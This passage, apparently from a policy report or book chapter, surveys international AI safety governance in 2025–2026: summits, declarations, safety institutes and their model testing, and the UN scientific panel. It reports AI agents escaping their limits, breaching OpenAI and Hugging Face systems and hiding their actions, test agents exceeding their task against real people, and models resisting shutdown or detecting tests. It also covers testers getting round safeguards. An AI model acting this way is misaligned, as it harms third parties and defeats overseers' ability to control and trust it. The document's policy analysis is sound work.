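The summits' most durable product is a scientific report. At Bletchley, governments supported a study, chaired by Bengio, of what researchers know about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. An interim version by 75 experts appeared just before the Seoul summit. The first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025, with 96 experts, and the second in February 2026, with more than 100.

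Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of a panel that advises the report's writers, and Britain's AI safety institute provides the secretariat. Bengio and the other writers have the final say over the content. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, member governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. The AI report can therefore include uncomfortable conclusions that diplomats might otherwise have softened, but governments can more easily ignore a report they haven't approved. The United States was represented on the panel for the first edition but did not back the second.

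The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society, and on methods for reducing these risks, but does not recommend policies. The 2026 edition found that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is, and that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities but not enough to cause one. This judgement predates most of the models released in 2026. Because AI can change a great deal between annual editions, its writers also published two shorter updates in late 2025.

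By Barrett's reasoning about thresholds, such a report would help most if it identified the point at which control would be lost. It has not done so, and it stresses how little evidence exists for many of the risks. It does give governments a common description of the problem, based on a far more thorough review of the evidence than the UN's opinion survey.

### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

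Macron brought governments and companies together again in Paris on 9 November 2026, outside the regular summit series. Participants signed a text known as both the Paris Declaration and the Paris Call. By then, Norway and Finland had issued a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, and the Security Council had discussed AI in September.

Support for the declaration grew while officials were still publishing its supporters' names. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted on 10 November, lists nine of each. The governments are Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft,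 Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The two versions also differ slightly in wording. In the Dutch version, the signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian version omits verification, which is the hardest of these to agree on and the most relevant to whether rivals can trust each other.

The signatories made three commitments:

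1. **A common framework for testing and managing risk.** Governments, researchers and developers will work towards shared standards and methods, with a focus on cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They will publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format and create a public collection of tests and tools.
2. **Responsibility for everyone involved.** Developers will disclose what their models can do, along with their limits and known risks, and will support independent evaluation "where appropriate". They will also build ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, even across borders.
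3. **Sharing information and early warnings.** The participants will improve how they report serious cyber incidents and failures of control. Governments will give whistleblowers secure channels for raising concerns.

The shutdown commitment goes further than the earlier government declarations because it covers unreleased models, which could escape control inside the laboratory before any customer has used them. But it is limited to operations within the developer's control, so it does not cover copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The signatories acknowledged the related danger that users will remove the safeguards from such models, but did not say what they would do about it.

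Other promises are looser. Independent evaluation must be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", which lets a company continue much as before. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. They set no deadline, budget or penalty. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth.

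The Dutch list includes neither the United States nor China, where companies build most of the leading models. It also omits every Chinese developer, as well as Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI, which all signed the Seoul commitments. Companies on the list agreed to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, the national authority at home is part of the US government, which did not sign. Other countries could still require these companies to meet standards as a condition of doing business there.

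Macron has suggested something similar for companies that stay outside. In a video message on 23 November, he said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, and that agreeing to the principles should be a condition of market access, according to a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026). That threat worked for the ozone treaty, whose members began with most of the world market, but the Paris group lacks that market power. American and Chinese developers have large home markets, and a country that shut out their models would deprive its own businesses of some of the best available. The threat would be more credible if the whole EU joined.

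### Bridgetown and the request for a framework within a year

Macron addressed his message to the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, which the United Nations hosted with Barbados on 23 November. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, as 谭 reported in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026). The United States planned to send a senior diplomat. The organisers expected Chinese experts to attend, had excluded military uses of AI from the discussions, and did not plan to negotiate a text.

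The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), its main request was for governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in the Global South's capacity to use and manage AI. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips and urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The agenda still covered both safety and access, but the organisers now presented access partly as a means to safety.

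Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the case for small countries as buyers of AI. She said that governments should be able to cut off access to a model in an emergency, as a condition of sale. She also agreed that a developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank. Both ideas could reduce some of the harm to countries that will never build a frontier model. However, cutting off access would stop a service only within one country and would do little about a system already running elsewhere.

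At the close, António Guterres called on the UN's members to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework and asked them to develop it within a year. He wanted it to include:

- shared safety measures, standards and approaches to testing;
- basic requirements for transparency;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- help for countries that could not otherwise put these into practice.

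He repeated the request at the Security Council the next day and added that the companies must be accountable too, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

It is not clear how much authority such a framework would have. Gill had said three days earlier that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems. Guterres asked for independent and credible oversight, which would require access to the models, and so the consent of companies or of the governments that regulate them. A voluntary guide to testing could be ready within a year, but mandatory oversight of developers would probably take much longer, judging by the Pandemic Agreement, which governments began negotiating in early 2022 and still cannot sign.

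Switzerland is due to host the next summit of the original series in Geneva in 2027. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 group of large economies that year, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes the United States, China and India, so it would bring together more of the governments that matter for frontier AI than Macron did in November. But it works by consensus, so any member could block a standard it disliked.

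## AI safety institutes and their international network

The standards Britain wants to take to the G20 would draw on the work of its AI safety institute. Britain and the United States announced the first two such institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries. The institutes let governments check developers' claims for themselves, but the British and American ones need the developers' consent and cannot stop a release.

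### How an institute tests a model

A test before release usually goes like this:

1. The institute and the developer sign a voluntary agreement on access and confidentiality.
2. The developer opens the new model to the testers, often in a version with weaker safeguards or none, so that they can see what it is capable of.
3. The testers look for dangerous abilities. They may ask the model to plan work with a pathogen, break into a simulated computer network or copy itself to another machine. They also try to talk the finished product out of its safeguards.
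4. They report to the developer and to other parts of their own government. They may publish a summary, usually without the details that would help an attacker.
5. The developer decides what to fix and whether to release the model.

Some of these tests have led to quick repairs. OpenAI said in September 2025 that American testers had found two unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. That December, British testers reported finding a way around the safeguards of every system they had tried, though it was getting harder. Experts needed about ten minutes to unlock help with biological misuse from one model, and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

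A test that finds no problems proves less than one that does, because the testers may have run out of time and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

Testing can also cause harm. In August 2026, the British institute disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its hacking tests. As it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had given the agents internet access to match a real attacker's tools, and in a few runs they went beyond their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most of its testing around the end of September.

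### Britain: a large institute without legal powers

Britain set up an AI taskforce in 2023 with £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute is part of a government department and has no statutory powers over developers. It has more than 100 technical staff, has tested over 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to the 2025–26 accounts of DSIT, the British science department. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, judging by a comparison in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

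In February 2025, three days after Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement, ministers renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They told it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and to leave aside bias and freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on loss of control, and still lists research on control and on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend).

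The institute's dependence on goodwill became a problem in September 2026. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the American government had tested them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An official said that the administration wanted to secure American systems first, and that the companies were American. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers.

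On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption had lasted 17 days, which could easily cover the whole period between finishing a model and releasing it.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Britain would need new legislation to compel access. Such a law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would not help much against a foreign government that told its companies to keep a model at home, since they could delay the British launch. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute offered to work out good practice with developers that might later become formal standards, and said it was not seeking to mandate requirements.

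### The United States: a small centre near the leading developers

The American institute opened within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department, after President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing in August 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 but kept the institute, which his administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

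The centre's remit changed more than Britain's did. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs it to focus on "demonstrable risks", and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not loss of control. The centre must also assess adversaries' systems, protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure American dominance of international standards.

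CAISI has nevertheless kept testing models. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can be classified.

The centre's position in late 2026 is weak. It receives 10 million dollars a year, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Its director was fired within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in. In August, members of Congress asked why it had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. It still issues guidance, including a draft on measuring how much AI increases a person's ability to do harm, on which NIST is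 collecting comments until February 2027. According to two former officials, the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics will influence the findings, while others hope the connection will bring the centre influence and money.

Other parts of the American government have meanwhile gained more say over model releases. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The order rules out compulsory licensing, as the law firm Taft explains in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

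In practice the scheme may be less voluntary. In July 2026, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* that the administration had begun choosing which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases. The administration completed the rules in August but had not published them by mid-October. At that point Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and asked whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. So Washington may well be able to delay a release, but its safety institute does not hold that power, and nothing obliges Washington to use it for the benefit of other countries.

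### Bodies of other kinds

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is both a regulator and a centre of expertise. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, require access to a model to evaluate it, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers come closest to a real check on developers, but a company can avoid the main effect of a withdrawal order by selling the model elsewhere.

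Singapore made an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in 2024, and the centre has since led much of the international testing described below. Japan's institute, a small body within a government information technology agency, coordinates several ministries and writes testing guides.

China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. It brings together universities, laboratories and state-backed research institutes and represents Chinese expertise abroad, so it has no close equivalent among the Western institutes. A separate body, the Cyberspace Administration, requires companies to assess and register chatbots before offering them to the public, with checks that mainly concern forbidden content.

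| Body | Form | Main work | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | Part of a government department | Testing and safety research | None |
| American centre | Part of a standards agency | Testing for national security | None of its own |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | Enforcing the AI Act | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
| Singapore's institute | University research centre | Research and joint testing | None |
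| Japan's institute | Part of a government agency | Guidance and coordination | None |
| China's association | Group of research institutions | Research and international contacts | None |

### The network and its joint tests

The institutes formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The network is not based on a treaty and has no common budget to which members must contribute.

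At the launch, governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, such as fake images and recordings. The American share, $3.8 million, was to come from the aid agency USAID, which the Trump administration closed the following year.

In December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The names of the network and its two largest institutes no longer included the word "safety". The narrower subject probably made it easier for the United States to stay. Two months later, NIST (2026) wrote that the American centre would continue to advocate for US interests in the network. The members met again in Seoul in 2026, according to the AI Security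 Institute (2026).

Joint tests are the network's most concrete work. American, British and Singaporean testers ran a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 in time for the San Francisco meeting. In 2025 Singapore led a larger exercise on whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. The participants tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts, about 600 in each of ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get around the safeguards. Another AI model judged the answers, and people who knew the language then reviewed them.

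Safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest against deliberate attempts to get around them. The automatic judge disagreed with the human reviewers often enough that the participants advised against relying on it alone. Literal translation also caused problems, because a request that is plainly criminal in one country may make little sense in another. The findings are modest, and the two models tested were not the most capable even then. The exercise was valuable mostly for its method, since few institutes could have found native speakers of all ten languages on their own.

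A third exercise, later in 2025, tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. The testers mainly wanted to learn how to evaluate agents, because small choices about the set-up can change an agent's score. The published lists of participants for the two 2025 exercises include every member of the network except the United States.

China's absence matters less for testing open-weight models, which foreign testers can examine once they are public. The American centre did this with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. But foreign testers cannot learn what models a Chinese developer is running internally, just as Chinese testers cannot see unreleased American models.

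### What the institutes add to the 2002 idea

Bostrom wanted states to provide a global public good together, and knowledge about AI risks is such a good. The British institute gives away Inspect, its software for testing AI models. Several other institutes, including the American one, use it without limiting Britain's own use. A country can also benefit from the repair of a flaw that it did not pay to find.

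Free-riding has not stopped this work, because Britain evidently thinks its own benefit is worth the cost. It spends nearly 40 times as much on its institute as the annual budget of the Biological Weapons Convention. But the arrangement is fragile because it depends on Britain's willingness to pay. If a future British government cut the money, no rule would oblige other countries to replace it, and the American institute's budget is far too small to do so.

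Any country can use free software, but a company or government can grant one country access to an unreleased model and deny it to another, as Britain discovered in September. Governments are also most likely to classify the most sensitive findings. The network therefore shares methods much more freely than early knowledge of a dangerous model, which a country would need in order to act in time.

One argument for such technical bodies is that they prepare the ground for a treaty. States could not enforce a limit on an AI system's hacking ability if testers in two countries got different scores for the same model. Joint tests can reveal such differences before anything important depends on them, and they give officials practice working together. The signatories of the November 2026 Paris declaration wanted the network to help make methods and results comparable across regions, according to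 the text published by the Government of the Netherlands. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the British institute could also develop verification technology and act as an honest broker, since it belongs to neither AI superpower.

The monitoring of nuclear tests provides a precedent for the AI network. In 1976, governments set up a group of scientists to study how an international network could detect underground explosions. Experts from both sides of the Cold War ran trial exchanges of earthquake data, and their work shaped the monitoring system for the test-ban treaty of 1996. Unlike the AI network, which does not include China, that group included the rivals whose nuclear tests the treaty was meant to stop. Even so, good monitoring methods did not settle the political disagreements, and the treaty still has not taken effect because several states that must ratify it, including the United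 States and China, have not done so.

Others see less need for a treaty if the institutes work well. Testers can change their methods within weeks, whereas the Pandemic Agreement is still waiting for its annex. Developers have their own reasons to fix flaws that could embarrass them or get them sued. Governments that reject binding rules may still cooperate on measurement, as the United States does. Countries can also add partners without a long negotiation. Britain and Norway agreed in November 2026 to exchange testing practices without creating legal obligations, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

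This can be enough when a developer wants to fix the problem and the repair is cheap. It is much less likely to be enough when the only adequate response is to delay a valuable model while a rival goes ahead. A shared test result may even make that decision harder, since the developer then knows that the model is dangerous and that nobody has promised to wait. The US government has also instructed the same centre that helps to develop common tests to resist foreign rules it considers burdensome, so better measurement will not necessarily bring the United States closer to accepting limits.

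## The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI

The network of AI safety institutes has ten members and does not include China. The United Nations has tried to include every country. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel to review the evidence on AI and an annual conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss it. Neither can inspect models or set rules, and the panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do.

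### From an advisory body to a resolution

António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2023, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. In their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), they recommended that the UN set up:

1. an international scientific panel;
2. a policy dialogue, meeting twice a year;
3. an exchange for technical standards;
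4. a network to help countries build up their expertise;
5. a global fund for countries that lack computing power and data;
6. a framework for governing training data;
7. an AI office in the UN Secretariat.

The members also considered an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce. They did not propose one, but thought states might need one if the risks became more serious.

Days later, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future, and committed to the panel and the dialogue. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), usually known as resolution 79/325, set up both but none of the other five proposals. It also cut the dialogue from the proposed two meetings a year to one. The fund was still a proposal in mid-2026. An existing UN office for digital technology does some of what the advisers wanted from an AI office,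 including running the panel's secretariat.

The mandate narrowed during negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica. In June 2025, the United Nations' draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) merely noted that the Compact dealt with the non-military domain. By July, another draft confined all activities of the panel and the dialogue to that domain, and the final text kept the limit. The panel therefore does not cover autonomous weapons or military uses of AI in chemistry and biology. Bostrom's 2019 worry about weapons that reward whoever strikes first is mostly outside the panel's remit.

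The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The European Union welcomed the consensus. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, warned jointly with China that its flexibility in the talks did not mean it had dropped its main demand, help with building capacity.

### Who sits on the panel and who pays

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Anyone could apply through an open call, and governments could nominate candidates. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The secretary-general then proposed a list for the General Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff are ineligible, and members must keep disclosing their conflicts of interest.

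The panel's members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, under a rule that one must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The United States and China each have two nationals on the panel.

The panel reviews existing research and does not conduct its own. It must publish one report a year and can add shorter thematic briefs when it thinks they are needed. The resolution requires the annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe policy options and what is known about them, but not recommend any of them.

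The resolution gave the panel no new budget. The Secretariat supports it from existing resources, and states, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose. In the panel's first report, its secretariat thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and one private donor, the Omidyar Network Fund. Every country can read the findings, so the other 190 UN members get a public good they have mostly not paid for. This arrangement works while the sums are small, but it could end if a few donors lost interest.

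### The vote of February 2026

The United States had let the resolution pass without a vote, but it demanded one in February 2026, when the Assembly came to appoint the members. The result was 117 to 2, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records:

| Position | Countries | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Against | United States | The panel and the dialogue overreach the UN's mandate and competence |
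| Against | Paraguay | None recorded |
| Abstained | Ukraine | The Russian nominee's ties to state institutions, including a state-owned bank |
| Abstained | Tunisia | None recorded |

The other 72 member states did not vote. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one appointment.

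This was a comfortable majority by the Assembly's usual standards. But according to the panel's figures, about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States, and another 15 per cent is in China. The United States, which voted no, matters more to the control of frontier AI than most of the countries that voted yes. Its opposition does not stop the panel from publishing, since a review of research needs nobody's permission, but it would matter much more if the UN tried to turn the findings into obligations.

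### A comparison with the climate panel

Diplomats often describe the new body as an equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Both review other people's research and both avoid prescribing policy, but they differ in most other respects:

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 195 governments, which nominate scientists as authors | 40 individuals |
| Main reports | A full assessment every five to seven years | One a year, plus thematic briefs |
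| Who approves the findings | Governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line | The panel alone |
| Negotiations it informs | The 1992 climate convention and later agreements | None on a treaty; an annual dialogue |

This design lets the AI panel work quickly. Its members first met in March 2026 and published a report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. But the design also makes the findings easier for governments to ignore, as with the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also leads.

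Access to evidence is a bigger difference. Anyone with the right instruments can measure carbon dioxide or CFCs in the air, but much of the evidence about frontier AI belongs to the companies that build it, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no power to demand it. The panel (2026) acknowledged that developers largely design the safety tests of their own products and that governments mainly see the results developers choose to share.

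The AI panel also reports to a conference that cannot negotiate a treaty, so there would be no obvious body to act on even a very clear finding.

### The preliminary report of July 2026

The panel divided its first report into seven areas:

1. AI science, advances and likely directions;
2. uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
3. economic effects;
4. security, systems and the environment;
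5. human rights, information and democracy;
6. culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety;
7. management, governance and reliability.

The report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. Much of it concerns harm that is already happening, such as sexual deepfakes, chatbots that encourage suicidal users, and AI's poor performance in most of the world's languages.

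The panel wrote that the gap between AI's abilities and the means of managing them "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It said AI could give novices the skills to do serious harm, for example with cyberattacks or biotechnology, or people could lose control of autonomous systems. The panel noted that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and leading models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

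The panel was more cautious about how large these dangers are. It said that AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but that the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, remain poorly understood. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio summarized the position by saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it improves.

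The panel's central problem is what it calls an evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence before they make decisions with large consequences, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) had described the same problem five months earlier.

The panel reports annually, but it cites research in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become three to eight times as long between reports. Researchers also need time to design, run and publish a study, so a report that reviews published work is already out of date in some respects when it appears.

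The panel considers the dilemma serious but not insurmountable. It describes three ways to shorten the delay: tests that evaluators keep changing so that models cannot memorise the answers, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release, including databases of incidents. All three have limitations. Few organisations have paid for realistic tests, outsiders need deeper access to study a closed model's internal workings, and nobody can monitor every downloaded copy of a model.

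The dilemma is much sharper for some risks than for others, a distinction the panel did not develop. One of its examples is software that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" when translating into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. Such an error could kill a patient, but people can notice it, measure how often it happens and correct it, even if waiting for evidence does harm in the meantime. If people permanently lost control of a powerful system, they could not use what they had learned. This is Bostrom's distinction between endurable and terminal risks, and the case for acting on incomplete evidence is strongest for the terminal ones. People would still have to decide carefully which action to take, because a rule made in haste can be a bad one.

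The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, but it came close in places. It wrote that rapid and coordinated international action on shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom between companies and countries. It also called a permanent UN platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". The United States, which thinks the UN should not be involved in this area, is unlikely to regard that as a purely scientific judgement.

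### The Geneva dialogue

The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). Ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting.

The resolution provides for a summary by the co-chairs, not an agreement between governments, so the Geneva meeting created no new obligations. The clearest results were side projects. France, Spain and the UN children's agency UNICEF formed a coalition on child safety. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that organises a large AI fair in the same week, launched a commission with more than 40 founding members, including people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. At its first meeting, the commission called for action on trust,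 access and practical uses of AI.

Many governments benefited just from attending. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, told UN News that developing countries fear falling too far behind to ever catch up, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). They can raise that concern more easily in a forum with 163 delegations than in a network of ten institutes.

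The UN is less able to restrain an AI developer. Nighat Dad, a Pakistani lawyer who served on the High-level Advisory Body, told Stokel-Walker that the power to slow AI development lies with a handful of companies and the governments that host them. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create both bodies, said that companies had called on governments to unite over AI safety but had not meaningfully participated at the UN. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggested that the UN concentrate on problems that no country can handle alone, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them.

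The second dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments beforehand to reach "common understandings" on priorities for international governance. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. States can also decide then whether the panel and the dialogue continue, and on what terms. Oweke expects no material change at the UN before that review, though any member can propose a separate resolution at any time.

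### The Hugging Face incident

The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, concerned a real failure of control. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing for cybersecurity work broke out of the limits the company had set and got into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No human directed the individual steps, and the agents tried to hide some of what they had done.

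OpenAI at first understood the episode mainly as a security problem. Its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* later attributed the episode to models that had used misaligned strategies, ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. The company called the breach the most severe such activity it had identified from its models and said an unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

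The panel drew on both companies' disclosures, an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR, and wider research. In the panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio described three conditions that researchers had long considered dangerous in combination: a system has a goal its developers did not intend, it can pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. All three had now occurred together outside a laboratory experiment.

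The panel's other conclusions are more restrained:

- **Stopping the agents proved little about the future.** More capable ones may be harder to monitor and better at finding loopholes.
- **The probability of a severe loss of control is unknown.** Some experts consider human extinction plausible and others dismiss it, and the panel found no reliable estimate. It did not treat this uncertainty as a sign of safety.
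- **Failures can cross borders.** No single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, so AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

The incident was only a partial loss of control, because OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for a time but people did stop them. The breach is good evidence that current training can produce agents that evade restrictions and hide that they are doing so. It is much weaker evidence about whether people could regain control of a far more capable system, which is the question that matters for existential risk.

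The panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt, including incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but the panel made no recommendations. Two days after publication, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI.

The brief addressed the evidence dilemma better than the annual report could, because it appeared about two months after the incident ended and well before the next annual report. It also brought AI and human extinction together in a UN scientific document. Boyd and Wilson had rarely found the two together when they searched the UN's records in 2020.

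### Who is responsible when an agent misbehaves?

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticizes the panel's definition of AI for leaving out the people behind the systems. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives", but it dropped that phrase in 2023. The EU's AI Act describes systems "designed" to operate with some autonomy, which implies that somebody designed them. The UN panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning who builds them or chooses their goals. Salvaggio expects policies based on such a definition to overlook the developers too.

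Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, made a similar complaint about the September brief. Dignum, a computer scientist, had served on the High-level Advisory Body that proposed the panel. The three argued that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that harmful shortcuts were the logical result of a fixed goal, few legitimate ways to reach it and weakly enforced rules. They also objected to phrases that attribute motives to software, such as a statement that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the benefit of the group.

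Both articles also object to the attention given to catastrophe. Salvaggio argues that warnings about existential risk give the industry free advertising by making its products seem enormously powerful. Tucker and colleagues consider the catastrophic scenarios scientifically contested and unnecessary, since a company's liability for the damage it causes is reason enough to act.

The panel's texts contain partial replies. In its July report, the panel wrote that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm from AI systems that influence people, a passage Salvaggio quotes with approval. In the September brief, it explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training, testing and access. The press release called neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson. The panel also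 discussed civil liability, but noted that courts would have to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses could exceed what one firm can pay. Tucker and colleagues found the disclaimer about wording unsatisfactory because the panel kept using the language it had qualified.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than the titles suggest. A system that takes harmful shortcuts because of how a company trained it is both misaligned and the company's responsibility. The critics are right that readers can overlook the company's responsibility. The panel's mandate may contribute to this, because it bars the panel from prescribing policy, and describing a model's behaviour fits that limit more easily than saying who should pay for the harm.

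Their case for relying on liability is weaker. Liability suits the Hugging Face breach, which had an identifiable developer and victim. A lawsuit can compensate a company for a break-in, and the prospect of one may make developers more careful. But a firm cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of damages deters less as the possible harm grows, and after an existential catastrophe there would be no court to award them. The advertising argument also does not bear on whether the danger is real, because a warning can benefit the industry and still be correct.

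## What the United States and China have agreed and refused

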